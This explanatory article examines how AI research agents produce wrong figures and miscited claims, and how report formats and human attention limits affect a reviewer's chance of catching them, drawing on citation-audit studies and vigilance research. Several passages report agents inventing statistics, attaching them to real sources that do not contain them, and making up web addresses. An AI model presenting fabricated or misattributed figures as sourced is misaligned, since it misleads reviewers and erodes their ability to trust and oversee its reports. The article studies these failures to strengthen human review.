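# How to format agent-written reports so that a tired reviewer can catch wrong figures

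## What the reviewer of an agent-written report has to catch

An agent is an AI system that searches, reads documents and writes a report over many steps without a person directing each one. AI companies often sell such systems as "deep research". An agent can go through dozens of documents and return several pages full of figures. A figure here is a number with its unit, its date and the thing it measures. Most of the claims that a reader could check individually contain a figure. A person then has to approve the report, often with little time and other work waiting.

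A report's format affects how much the reviewer can check. Many agents supply source links, which lead to a whole document or web page. A claim-level citation instead links a single claim to the passage or table cell that supposedly supports it. Designers can also add flags, which mark figures that may be wrong or unsupported, and diff views, which show only the differences between two versions or two readings of the same material.

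### Wrong figures that reached the client

In August 2025 the new chief executive of Wellington City Council in New Zealand commissioned the consulting firm Deloitte to look for savings. The report cost NZ$435,000 and came out that November. Deloitte used full-time employees per 1,000 households as its benchmark and concluded that the council had 330 more staff than it should, according to RNZ's *Deloitte report suggests Wellington City Council has 330 more staff* (2025). Removing the 330 would shrink the workforce by 18.5% and save $33.9 million on average.

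The figure of 330 was wrong. Wong (2026) reported in *Mayor* that Deloitte had double-counted current employees with vacant roles and had relied on three-year-old employment data from the Taxpayers' Union, a pressure group. A council paper of August 2026 listed further errors. Deloitte had costed every employee at a full-time salary, whatever hours they worked, and had assumed that any role with "project" in its title was a duplicate job. It had overstated staffing costs by $21.5 million. The paper gave 284 as a more accurate excess, but that figure still relied on other doubtful assumptions.

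Andrew Little, the mayor, said in a radio interview in September 2026 that AI had written "large chunks" of the report, but he did not specify which ones. Wong reports no evidence that AI caused the miscounts, and people also double-count staff without using AI. Deloitte has stood by its work, and a spokesperson said that the firm uses AI tools where appropriate and that a human has to sign off the findings. The case therefore shows how wrong figures look to the person receiving them, rather than what agents do wrong. These figures came from real staffing data and looked plausible, and nine months after publication the council was still adding to the list of errors. On the day of release, a union leader had pointed out that the fine print included an instruction to validate the assumptions before relying on them. That warning applied equally to every number, so it did not help readers decide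 which ones to check.

KPMG, another large consulting firm, took down an October 2025 report on AI agents and customer experience after UBS, the UK's National Health Service and others disputed its descriptions of their AI use, according to The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report*. In *Chasing the Hallucinations*, GPTZero, which sells citation-checking software, judged only five of the report's 45 citations accurate and about half of the cited claims apparently fake or misattributed. GPTZero infers that KPMG used an AI research tool, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) lists the extent of AI involvement as unconfirmed.

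### How an agent compiles a report, and where a figure goes wrong

Agents differ in design, but their work consists of searching, reading, extracting, combining and writing. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the core as a loop. The agent queries a search engine and gets back a ranked list of titles, web addresses and short snippets. It fetches some of the pages and searches again, until it decides to stop and write.

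Larger systems divide this work among several agents. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) analyzed three open-source systems in which a "searcher" condenses web pages, a "researcher" turns the results into notes with citations, and an "orchestrator" assembles the final report. They compare the process to a game of telephone. Each of the three agents may reword a figure before the reviewer sees it.

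An agent may stop searching too early, or take a number from a search snippet without opening the page to check the year or table heading. Yu and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini, a small model, failed 20 of 100 difficult web search tasks through this kind of skimming. Agents can also use data from the wrong period. *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, includes cases in which agents used current web data although the question had set an earlier cutoff. An agent could equally report an outdated figure because an older page ranked higher than its update. GPTZero found user numbers for the health-booking company Doctolib in KPMG's 2025 report that seem to date from 2022.

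An agent may also fail to read a source because the page has disappeared or the website blocks automated visitors. In the same web-search test, a second model, MiroThinker-30B, ran into such blocks in 392 of 4,666 steps. The agent often recovers by trying another page, but it may also write the report without having read the document.

When an agent extracts a number from a sentence or table, it can lose the context that qualified it, such as the year at the head of the column, the word "projected", or a footnote on who counts as a patient. Extraction went fairly well in the systems that Hirsch and colleagues examined, as long as the agent handled one document at a time. In Nvidia's AI-Q, only 3.8% of the snippets cut from single pages had lost context they needed. However, Hirsch and colleagues did not test table cells, and many figures are in tables.

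Agents did much worse when they combined documents. In AI-Q's research notes, which merge several sources, 70.8% of the sampled sentences contained a mistake. That count includes missing citations as well as false content, and a fairly weak model wrote the notes, so the merging alone may not explain the gap. In one case, an agent wrote that PwC's $1 billion investment in AI was roughly 0.5% of the firm's annual fee income, and cited a PwC press release. The press release gives the $1 billion but no percentage. The agent had taken the percentage from other documents and dropped their citations. This made the percentage a misattributed figure, meaning that its cited source does not support it, though another source may. The agent lost the figure's provenance, which is the record of where it came from, including any calculation made on the way.

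Agents also have to reconcile sources that disagree, and Yu and colleagues saw them rely on whichever source they had encountered first. They can also count people twice when they add up numbers from overlapping lists, as Deloitte did.

An agent may invent figures to fill gaps when it writes a report. If it is reporting on ten regions and found numbers for only nine, it may supply the tenth itself, a fabricated figure that neither appears in the documents nor follows from them. Yu and colleagues found unsupported content in 80 of 100 runs with the research system Step-DR and in 25 with another, Open Deep Research. In TrajectoryKit, a system that runs on a small model, Hirsch and colleagues found that the orchestrator repeatedly attached precise, invented statistics to real sources that did not contain them. Better models than these are now available and may do this less. In AI-Q, whose orchestrator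 uses a stronger model, 84.7% of the errors in the final reports still began with the orchestrator, but about seven in ten of those were citation faults and the rest were invented content.

In the finished report, a number that the agent made up looks the same as one it copied correctly.

### Forty figures, five of them wrong

This case and its numbers are invented. A health official asks an agent for a report on hospital waiting times in ten regions, A to J. The agent reads 25 documents, including regional statistics, hospital annual reports and a national audit. It returns a report with 40 figures, each with a citation. Five of the figures are wrong. The official has 20 minutes to approve the report or send it back.

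| Error | Sentence in the report | What the documents contain |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated median | "The median wait for a hip replacement in Region C was 94 days in 2025." | The cited page has no median wait. Neither does any other document, and none has the data to work one out. |
| Percentage credited to the wrong document | "In Region F, 38% of patients waited more than 18 weeks." | The cited annual report has no such percentage. The 38% comes from the national audit. |
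| 2023 value given as 2025 | "The average wait in Region B was 71 days in 2025." | The cited table has 71 days for 2023 and 83 days for 2025. |
| Projection stated as a measurement | "Region H's waiting list fell to 12,400 patients by December 2025." | The cited plan dates from March 2025 and has 12,400 as a forecast. |
| Total that counts some patients twice | "Across the ten regions, 412,000 patients were waiting at the end of 2025." | The ten cited lists do add up to 412,000. A footnote in a separate national document reveals that 23,000 patients are on two lists, which leaves 389,000 people. |

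These numbers all look plausible. The 38% is even true, and an official who knows Region F might accept it; the harm comes later, when somebody asks for the source or how the auditors defined a wait. The 71 days and the 12,400 patients both appear in the documents the agent cited, but they are still wrong because those documents don't support the claims. A source supports a claim if someone reading only that source would conclude that the claim is true as worded, and nobody reading the Region B table would conclude that the average wait in 2025 was 71 days.

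### Four conditions for a citation to work

The usual argument for citations is that readers can check the source instead of trusting the agent. For any given figure, this works only if the link opens, the source supports the figure, the reviewer reads the source, and the reviewer notices any mismatch. Each of these conditions can fail on its own.

If the health authority has moved the page with the Region B table since the agent read it, the report's link no longer leads there. The table still exists somewhere and would quickly expose the error, but the official has only 20 minutes and won't search for it. Other links never worked, because agents sometimes make up web addresses. Hirsch and colleagues also found that one system, MS-Agent, sometimes cited the internal labels of its own notes, which mean nothing to a reader.

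A working link can still lead to a source that doesn't contain the figure. The official who clicks the citation for the 38% finds a genuine annual report from the right region, but the percentage is not in it. Studies of agents' citations regularly find this problem. In a similar case from KPMG's report, GPTZero traced a passage about AI agents at a Japanese railway company to a 2019 press release that does not mention AI. The national total is even harder to check. Each of the ten regional counts has a sound source, but no document contains their sum. To see anything wrong, the official would need to know how the total was calculated and that the regional lists overlap.

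An official with 20 minutes to check 40 figures has 30 seconds for each, including the time it takes to read the report. The official will open a few links, probably for figures that seem odd. The figure of 94 days does not seem odd, so nobody opens its link, even though the link works and the page would show whether the figure is right. Tiredness makes this worse. A page dense with citations may also reassure the official enough to skip the checks, which would be over-reliance, meaning accepting AI output when it is wrong.

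Checking the source may not be enough either. The official opens the plan for Region H, searches for "12,400", finds it and moves on, missing the word "forecast" in the caption two lines up. Searching for a number confirms only the digits, and three of the five wrong figures pass that test: the 71 days, the 12,400 patients, and the 412,000, which anyone with a calculator can reproduce from the ten lists.

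### Counting the errors caught

A short formula turns this into something that allows comparisons between formats:

*expected errors caught = errors present × share checked × catch rate*

The share checked is the fraction of the report's figures that the reviewer compares with a source. The catch rate is the chance that a reviewer who checks a wrong figure recognises it as wrong. Figures that their sources don't support add to the errors in the report. Dead links and skipped checks lower the share checked, and mismatches that the reviewer overlooks lower the catch rate.

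Suppose the official spends two minutes per figure, carefully reading the text around it on the cited page. Not counting the time to read the report itself, the official can check ten figures, a share of 0.25. These checks can expose four of the five errors, a catch rate of 0.8. They miss the fifth because the footnote about overlapping lists is in a different document. The expected catch is 5 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 1, so on average four wrong figures go through. If the official picks the ten figures at random, there is a 22% chance that none of the five wrong ones is among them.

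The formula assumes that a reviewer is as likely to check a wrong figure as a right one. If flags steer the reviewer towards wrong figures, the formula gives an underestimate. It also leaves out false alarms, which are correct figures that a reviewer rejects or a flag marks as doubtful. These take time too.

Because the two factors multiply, a format can raise one, lower the other and leave the reviewer no better off. A layout that made the official read every caption and footnote, including those in related documents, might push the catch rate to 1. But each check would take four minutes, leaving time for only five, and the expected catch would drop to 5 × 0.125 × 1, or about 0.6.

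Suppose instead that the format prints a short excerpt beside each claim with the number highlighted, and the official starts just comparing digits. Only the 94 days and the 38% fail that comparison, so the catch rate halves to 0.4. If a check takes 40 seconds, the official gets through 30 figures and can expect to catch 1.5 errors, compared with 1 from careful reading. If it takes a minute, the official checks only 20 figures and can expect to catch 1 error, the same as with careful reading. At either speed, comparing digits can't catch the old value or the forecast, each of which had a one-in-four chance of being caught by careful reading.

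## How often agents' citations fail to support the claim

A citation works if its link opens, and it is relevant if the linked page covers the same topic as the claim. A working, relevant citation can still fail to support the claim.

An AI model answering a question about the long-term safety of mRNA vaccines wrote that efficacy against symptomatic COVID-19 had stayed at about 91%, and cited a paper by its PubMed number. Jeong (2026), in *OpenBioRQ*, looked up the PubMed number and found a real article, but it was an eye study that never mentions a vaccine. The 91% was roughly correct, and the model had named the right trial in its text.

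Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, planted a subtler error in a test document. They wrote that the Taylor series is a finite sum and cited an online calculus textbook. The textbook covers the Taylor series but defines it as an infinite sum. A reviewer who opens the eye study sees at once that something is wrong, but the calculus page looks right, and only a reviewer who reads the definition will notice the mismatch.

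### Fourteen models, three scores

In *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), Onweller, Lumer and colleagues at the consulting firm PwC measured these three properties separately. They tested 14 language models on 130 research questions from two public benchmarks. For each question, an agent searched the web and wrote a report. Its instructions set a citation format and a minimum amount of searching.

A program without any AI then split each report into sentences and paired every sentence with its citations. If a citation stood at the end of a passage, the program also assigned it to all the earlier sentences in that passage that had no citation of their own. It fetched each cited page and gave every pair three yes-or-no scores:

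- **Link:** the pair passes if the page returns readable content. A missing page, a paywall, a block on automated visitors or a timeout counts as a failure.
- **Relevance:** an AI judge compares the sentence with the page text, cut to 5,000 characters, and decides whether they share a topic.
- **Facts:** an AI judge compares the sentence's facts, numbers and dates with the page. The pair passes if the page supports them or is consistent with them. It fails if the page contradicts them, lacks them or leaves the judge uncertain.

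| Model | Link works | Page on topic | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Pixtral Large (open) | 100.0% | 64.9% | 51.4% |
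| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (open) | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |
| OSS-120B (open) | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

For the 11 models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, links worked at least 94% of the time and pages were on topic at least 80% of the time, but the judge found that the cited page supported the claim in only 39% to 77% of the pairs. GPT-5.4 had one broken link in 2,159 checks, but fewer than half of its citations passed the fact check. The three models with downloadable weights produced a cited report for only 17% to 40% of the questions, so their scores are based on those reports alone.

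If these rates applied to a report with 40 cited figures, about nine citations would fail with Claude Opus 4.5 and about 24 with GPT-5 Mini. Many of those figures would still be correct but come from a different page, like the 38% in the hospital report, so rejecting all of them would produce a lot of false alarms. But the official who opens a link and doesn't find the number can't tell whether the figure is wrong or only miscited without more work.

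### More searching, less support

In a second test, Onweller and colleagues limited how many tool calls an agent could make, where a tool call is a single action such as running a search or opening a page. They tried seven limits with two models. Links worked and pages were on topic at least 92% of the time at every limit. The share of citations with factual support fell:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
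|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The paper's summary gives the average drop as about 42%, but this figure is in percentage points. It is the average of a 62-point drop for GPT-5.4 and a 22-point drop for Claude Opus 4.6. Relative to their starting scores, GPT-5.4 lost 79% and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 28%.

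Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload. It may also come from a change in the reports themselves. An agent that makes two tool calls can do little more than restate a page or two, while one that makes 150 can compare and combine many pages into a sentence that no single page supports. This would fit Hirsch and colleagues' finding that agents inside research systems made far more mistakes when merging documents than when handling one at a time.

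More than half of GPT-5.4's decline came between 2 and 10 calls. Its score then changed little up to 100 calls and dropped another 20 points at the last limit. That last drop needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. The samples may also be small. Claude Opus 4.6's three scores at 50 calls (98.0%, 98.0% and 61.2%) are consistent with a sample of 49 citations, which would give the 61.2% a margin of error of about 14 points either way. In the main test, where the leading models made between 73 and 211 calls, GPT-5.4 scored 47.7%, at least ten points more than at 70 or 100 calls here. GPT-5.4's decline is too large to be chance, but the smaller decline for Claude Opus 4.6 is less certain.

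An agent that opens 25 documents, like the one in the hospital example, needs at least 25 tool calls. With a limit of 30 calls, about seven in ten of Claude Opus 4.6's citations passed, compared with about four in ten of GPT-5.4's.

### What could push the scores up or down

The fact check depends on an AI judge. The PwC team calibrated it by reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand, which is enough to catch a badly written instruction but too few to measure the judge's error rate precisely. Leung and colleagues, from the same team, later tested eight AI judges on the same pipeline. They wrote a long document on 25 topics and altered about 60% of its claims, for example by changing a date, inflating a number or presenting old information as current. Six AI models labelled the 624 pairs of sentence and citation, and a human reviewer checked every label.

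The judges rejected between 86% and nearly 100% of the altered claims, depending on the type of alteration. The GPT-5.4-mini judge also rejected 18% of the citations that did support their claims, and the GPT-OSS-120B judge rejected 47%.

Errors of that size can greatly affect the 39% to 77% scores. Suppose 80% of an agent's citations support their claims, and the judge wrongly rejects 30% of those and wrongly accepts 5% of the rest. The measured score would be 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.05, or 57%, which is near the middle of the range for the leading models. This correction is rough because Leung and colleagues used a single, deliberately difficult document with only about 115 supported pairs, but it suggests that actual support could be well above the published scores.

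The 5,000-character cut (about 800 words) may lower them too, since a long annual report may have its waiting-time table on page 60. The paper mentions the cut only for the relevance score and describes the fact check as using the retrieved source, but its pseudocode passes the same page text to both judges. If the cut applied to both, every figure beyond the cut would have counted as unsupported.

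Counting absent or uncertain facts as failures is right for a reviewer's purposes, but the score then mixes agents' mistakes with technical ones, such as a table that the program failed to extract from a page. The score could also miss some failures. A pair passes if the page is merely "consistent" with the claim, so a lenient judge could accept a sentence that the page never confirms.

Assigning one citation to all the uncited sentences before it probably lowers the scores. The agent may have meant the citation only for the last sentence and drawn the others from elsewhere or from its own reasoning. This also makes comparisons between models less fair, because more sentences can fail this way when a model cites once per paragraph than when it cites after every sentence. Scoring each pair of sentence and citation separately probably lowers the scores too. If a sentence takes one number from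 each of two pages and cites both, neither page supports the whole sentence, so both citations may fail.

The number of questions is also unclear. Success rates such as 83.3% and 16.7% cannot come from 130 questions per model, but could come from 30. More of these features lower the support score than raise it. The order of models with similar scores in the table means little, and so does the exact size of the gap between relevance and support.

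### Dead links and invented ones

A link can fail because the page has gone or because it never existed. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) separated the two cases in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*. They requested about 23,000 web addresses from reports by ten systems of 2024 and 2025, then looked up the dead ones in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. If the archive had no copy, they counted the address as invented.

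The share of cited web addresses that did not open ranged from 5.4% for GPT-4.1 to 18.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research. The share counted as invented ranged from 3.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search to 13.3% for the same Gemini agent, which gave 113 addresses per question. For OpenAI's deep research agent, 10.1% of addresses were dead, but about two-thirds of those pages had once existed. The archive does not hold every page, so some addresses counted as invented were probably real.

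In a second set of 168,000 web addresses, taken from answers to experts' questions, 4.2% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's were dead, compared with 8.5% of GPT-5.1's and 9.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Claude's rate rose to 17.4% on healthcare questions. At that rate, a hospital report with 40 citations would have about seven dead links.

Onweller and colleagues found fewer broken links for most of their models than Rao and colleagues did, even though only Onweller's group counted blocked pages as failures. Their models were mostly newer. Many of the older reports had also come from a ready-made collection, so the pages they cited had had time to disappear. Cited pages can also disappear before a reader opens an agent's report a year after approval.

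Rao and colleagues reduced dead links by giving three models a small program that checks whether an address opens and letting them replace bad links before finishing. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Paywalls and blocks on automated visitors made it unclear whether another 10% to 20% of addresses worked, though most of those pages turned out to be live. A much smaller model, GPT-5-nano, used the program but kept proposing addresses already marked as bad. Checking links does not make the cited pages more likely to support the claims. GPT-5.4's links were already almost perfect in the PwC test, so the check would have changed little there.

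### Why other studies report different rates

*DeepTRACE*, by Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues, put 303 questions to nine public products through their websites, as an ordinary user would. The published results are as of 27 August 2025. An AI judge compared every statement in an answer with every source the product had listed, about 80,000 comparisons in all. Citation accuracy, the share of citations whose source supports the statement, was 79.1% for GPT-5's deep research mode, 72.3% for You.com's, 62.1% for Microsoft Copilot's Think Deeper and 58.0% for Perplexity's. Gemini's was 50.3% in the paper's results table but 40.3% in its text.

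GPT-5 with ordinary web search scored only 31.4%, so the software around a model can matter as much as the model. The scores exclude the roughly 15% of pages that would not open, so products were not penalized for dead links. The judge's ratings correlated only moderately with people's, at 0.62 on 100 test cases.

Comparing statements with all the listed sources can also separate misattributed figures from those that no listed source supports. In GPT-5's deep research mode, 12.5% of relevant statements had no support anywhere in the list. For Perplexity the share was 97.5%, even though 58.0% of its citations were accurate. Perplexity gave about one citation per five statements, so citation accuracy did not cover most of its report.

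Jeong audited 4,863 citations by three models with downloadable weights (GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash). The models answered unsolved biomedical questions using ten scientific databases. Only about 35 of the citations, or 0.7%, had invented identifiers. An AI judge read the title and abstract of each real paper and found that 37.4% of the citations fully supported the claim, 46.7% partly supported it and 15.9% did not support it at all. A second AI judge, from a different company, found that 10.6% did not support the claim, and non-expert human checkers flagged fewer still. When the first judge read the full text of 149 papers, it found that 16.1% did not support the claim, so relying on abstracts does not seem to explain the failures.

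The 15.9% failure rate in Jeong is not directly comparable with the PwC test, where between 23% and 61% of the leading models' citations failed, because the PwC judge had no category for partial support. If Jeong had counted partial support as failure, the rate would have been 62.6%. Partial support is often not good enough for a figure, as with the 71 days in Region B.

Studies also differ in what they count. Hirsch and colleagues measured how many of the sentences that needed a citation had one that supported them. The share was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. On a larger set of questions, AI-Q scored 64.5% on this measure, and 87.6% of the citations it gave supported the claim. A sentence that needs a citation but has none lowers the first score and does not affect the second. Telling AI-Q's main agent not to use uncited information raised the first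 score to 69.6%.

Some medical studies judge whole answers rather than individual claims. One such study, reviewed in *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), found that half or more of the answers were not fully supported by their sources. A single unsupported claim is enough to fail an answer, so this rate will be higher than the rate of unsupported claims.

| Study | Systems | What it counts | Share that passed |
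|---|---|---|---|
| Onweller and colleagues | 11 leading models, up to spring 2026 | Pairs of sentence and citation | 39–77% |
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | Deep research products, August 2025 | Citations to pages that opened | 39–79% |
| Jeong | Three models with downloadable weights, 2026 | Citations to real papers | 37% in full, 84% at least in part |
| Hirsch and colleagues | Three open-source systems, 2026 | Sentences that need a citation | 7–59% |

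All of these studies find that the presence of a citation is a poor guide to whether the source supports the claim, but they don't yield a single error rate that applies to any report. A supplier who advertises "90% citation accuracy" should be able to say how that figure counts uncited sentences, partial support and pages that would not open.

### Newer models and closed document sets

All the models in the PwC test predate GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) rated reports from more recent systems in November 2026. ChatGPT Deep Research with GPT-6 scored 86.1 out of 100 for evidence, Kimi K3 76.6, Claude Opus 5 69.6, Gemini 3.7 Flash 46.1 and Qwen 3.8 Max 39.6. The scores rate source quality and support, partly by comparing reports with each other, so a score of 86 does not mean that 86% of citations held up. The AI judge matched people's preferences on evidence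 in only 59% of report pairs, its lowest agreement on any of the five qualities. The scores suggest that recent systems still differ widely, but they can't show whether support has improved since the spring.

*Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026) reports a test from August 2026 in which research agents searched for papers on calcium binding and extracted the values reported in them. Averaged over seven data fields, accuracy was 39.9% for Claude Opus 4.8, 37.1% for GPT-5.5 and 34.6% for Edison, a specialist research agent. Even the best agent missed about half of the papers that experts had chosen, so missing papers may account for some of the errors. The test did not measure whether citations supported the agents' claims.

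Citations seem to support the claims in short answers more often than those in long reports. In an analysis of the summaries that Google shows with its search results, one in nine claims lacked support in the cited sources (reported by Petrova, 2026, in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries*). The PwC results at two tool calls fit this pattern, although neither finding isolates length as the cause.

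There is less evidence for agents that work from a fixed set of files, such as the 25 documents in the hospital example. Onweller and colleagues tested only web search. In a closed set, files seldom disappear and software can easily reject a citation to a document that isn't there, but a real document can still fail to support the claim. *AtomCite* (2026) presents a checker that compares each claim with an image of the cited page from a long document and tries to correct bad citations. Precision rose from 34.3% to between 87% and 90%. The 34.3% applies only to the citations in the test and isn't an estimate of how often agents cite correctly, but the improvement suggests that software could use such checks to warn reviewers. A two-person audit also found that errors in automatic labels were large enough to reverse the ranking of checkers, which is another reason not to read much into small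 differences between AI-judged scores.

### What a working, on-topic link would hide

If every link in the hospital report opens, all five wrong figures would pass the first two PwC tests, because each cited document is real and deals with hospital waiting times. An official who opens each link and checks only for the region's name would approve all five.

The third test, which checks facts, would catch the 94 days, the 38% and, if the judge reads the column heading, the 71 days. It might miss the 12,400 patients, because a judge that accepts anything "consistent" with the page could accept the forecast.

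A judge that checks the total against one source at a time would reject the 412,000 all ten times, but it would reject a correct total just as often. If the judge instead added up the ten cited lists, it would accept the 412,000 even though that figure includes double counting.

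## How people check when time and attention are short

The official has to find the five wrong figures in the hospital report without knowing that there are five. Most people say they check what AI gives them. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025, and used one question to ask whether, why and how they checked AI output. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer, 75% said they checked at least sometimes, including 13% who said they always did. Another 24% said they checked rarely or never.

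Other surveys seem to contradict this. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, quote a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying it, and an EY survey in which fewer than a third of users regularly verified it. All of these results could be true of the same people. Someone who looks up one answer a week checks "at least sometimes" and also relies on a lot of unverified output. None of the percentages measures how much of the output people check, so a person who compares one figure in forty with its source still counts as someone who checks.

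In Kelley's survey, 11% said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they know. Kelley and colleagues warn that this habit fails when errors are hard to spot. The 94 days and the 12,400 patients, for example, don't look suspicious. A survey by Ryser and colleagues of 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, shows how people come to rely on this habit. About two-thirds of the AI users had noticed a false answer, and 58% of those had recognized it by its poor quality, but people couldn't report the well-written false answers they had believed.

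Some of the people who don't check use AI only for entertainment. Others checked at first and stopped after a run of good answers. One wrote, "I don't check the results because I'm using AI to be quick", and an official with 20 minutes is in a similar position. Telling such people that AI can make mistakes would probably add little, because 70% of respondents already thought it makes mistakes at least sometimes. Respondents disliked general warnings and preferred wording that told them to check, and some wanted to know how to check quickly.

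### Sixteen researchers at work

Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026), in *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, watched how people check rather than relying only on their accounts of it. Sixteen academic researchers each spent half an hour using an AI tool of their choice, usually ChatGPT, on a task from their own work, while sharing their screens and thinking aloud. They didn't know the study was about checking.

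The researchers all drew on what they already knew. They tended to check when an answer clashed with that knowledge, when a bold statement had no reference, or when a summary didn't sound like the paper's authors. One noticed that the AI had merged two items in a list and went back to the paper. Researchers who were new to a topic had less to compare an answer with, and often didn't check at all. The reviewer of an agent's report usually has the same problem, because people use an agent so that nobody else has to read the 25 documents.

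People most often checked a claim by opening the source and looking for it. One researcher pasted the phrase "mind perception theory" from ChatGPT's answer into the search box of the cited paper and found nothing. Deleting the word "theory" brought up the passage. Similar searches failed for others because the AI had reworded the source, or because they couldn't remember the exact wording by the time they opened it. Some links led to a missing page or the wrong one. One researcher asked ChatGPT for sources three times and got invented references in a neat academic format. Another rejected a paper because the tool had wrongly labeled it a systematic review.

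Six of the 16 put off checking until they needed the information for a paper, thesis or other product. Visani Scozzi and colleagues point out that this need may never arise. Six noticed inaccuracies and accepted them, which can be sensible when the detail doesn't matter. One saw "GPT-4" in a summary where the paper had studied GPT-4v, and decided the two were effectively the same.

Finding one item correct also made people less likely to check the next. One researcher, who had received inaccurate quotations from ChatGPT before, checked the second quotation in an answer, found it correct, and skipped the other three. In the hospital report, 35 of the 40 figures are right, so an official who checks one at random has an 88% chance of getting the same reassuring result while all five wrong figures remain among the other 39.

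The study did not count the errors that people missed, and most quick decisions not to check went unrecorded because people don't say them aloud. The participants' profession also depends on accurate sources, so a busy official would probably check less than they did.

### Clock hands, suitcases and a flight simulator

Even people who want to check miss things, and human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have measured three of the reasons.

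Attention declines over a long watch. During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force found that its radar operators became less efficient over a shift. *Performance-linked visual feedback slows response times during a sustained attention task* describes how the psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced the problem in 1948 with a blank clock. A pointer moved around the clock in short, regular steps. People watched it for two hours and responded whenever it jumped twice the usual distance. After about half an hour, they began to miss more of the jumps.

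*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the 75 years of research that followed. Mackworth found that a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. In another early experiment, a 30-second pause every five minutes made the decline much smaller. Researchers still disagree about the cause. People may get worse at telling a signal from ordinary movement, become more reluctant to report a doubtful one, or stop looking. The first two would make a reviewer miss more of the wrong figures they check, and the third would make them check fewer figures.

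The clock test is only loosely similar to reviewing a report. The pointer's jump lasts a moment, whereas a wrong figure stays on the page, and the official's 20 minutes would be over before the decline Mackworth found set in. The finding applies better to someone approving their sixth report of the afternoon.

People also miss rare things more often than common ones. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people searched for targets in simulated baggage screening. When the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets they missed rose fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Trained radiologists and airport security officers show the same effect. Data from a mobile game about airport screening suggest that how often each item appears matters too. Players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but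 only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. By analogy, a reviewer who keeps finding dead links may get good at spotting them and still overlook a forecast.

The effect is already large at error rates like that of the hospital report, where one figure in eight is wrong. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed an experiment in which students classified images of blood cells as cancerous or healthy. When one image in ten showed a cancerous cell, the students missed 51% of the cancerous cells, although they knew the proportion in advance. Taking the majority verdict of seven students slightly increased the share missed, because a majority vote helps catch cancerous cells only if each person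 is more likely than not to recognize one. An office that adds reviewers should therefore look into any figure that one of them doubts, rather than put it to a vote.

People may miss rare items partly because their attention fades. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tracked how often 60 people's thoughts drifted while they searched for rare or common targets. They concluded that mind wandering was the main reason people missed the rare ones.

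The third effect is deference to a machine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as relying too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993) is the classic experiment on complacency, a closely related problem. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft for four half-hour sessions, steering and managing the fuel by hand while an automatic system watched for malfunctions. They were supposed to notice any that it missed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some people and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system noticed substantially fewer of its failures. People whose only task was to monitor the system did well. A busy person checking a dependable agent's work therefore faces both of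 the conditions under which people missed more failures.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of this research, reports that experts and novices both show automation bias, and that neither training nor instructions prevent it. Newer evidence suggests this is too pessimistic. Of the studies of AI advice collected in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine found automation bias and four did not. Many of the nine paid online workers to make judgments in which they had no stake, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies in which experts did something close to their real job found much weaker bias, or none. An official who will have to answer for the waiting times may therefore be less prone to this bias than a volunteer in a laboratory.

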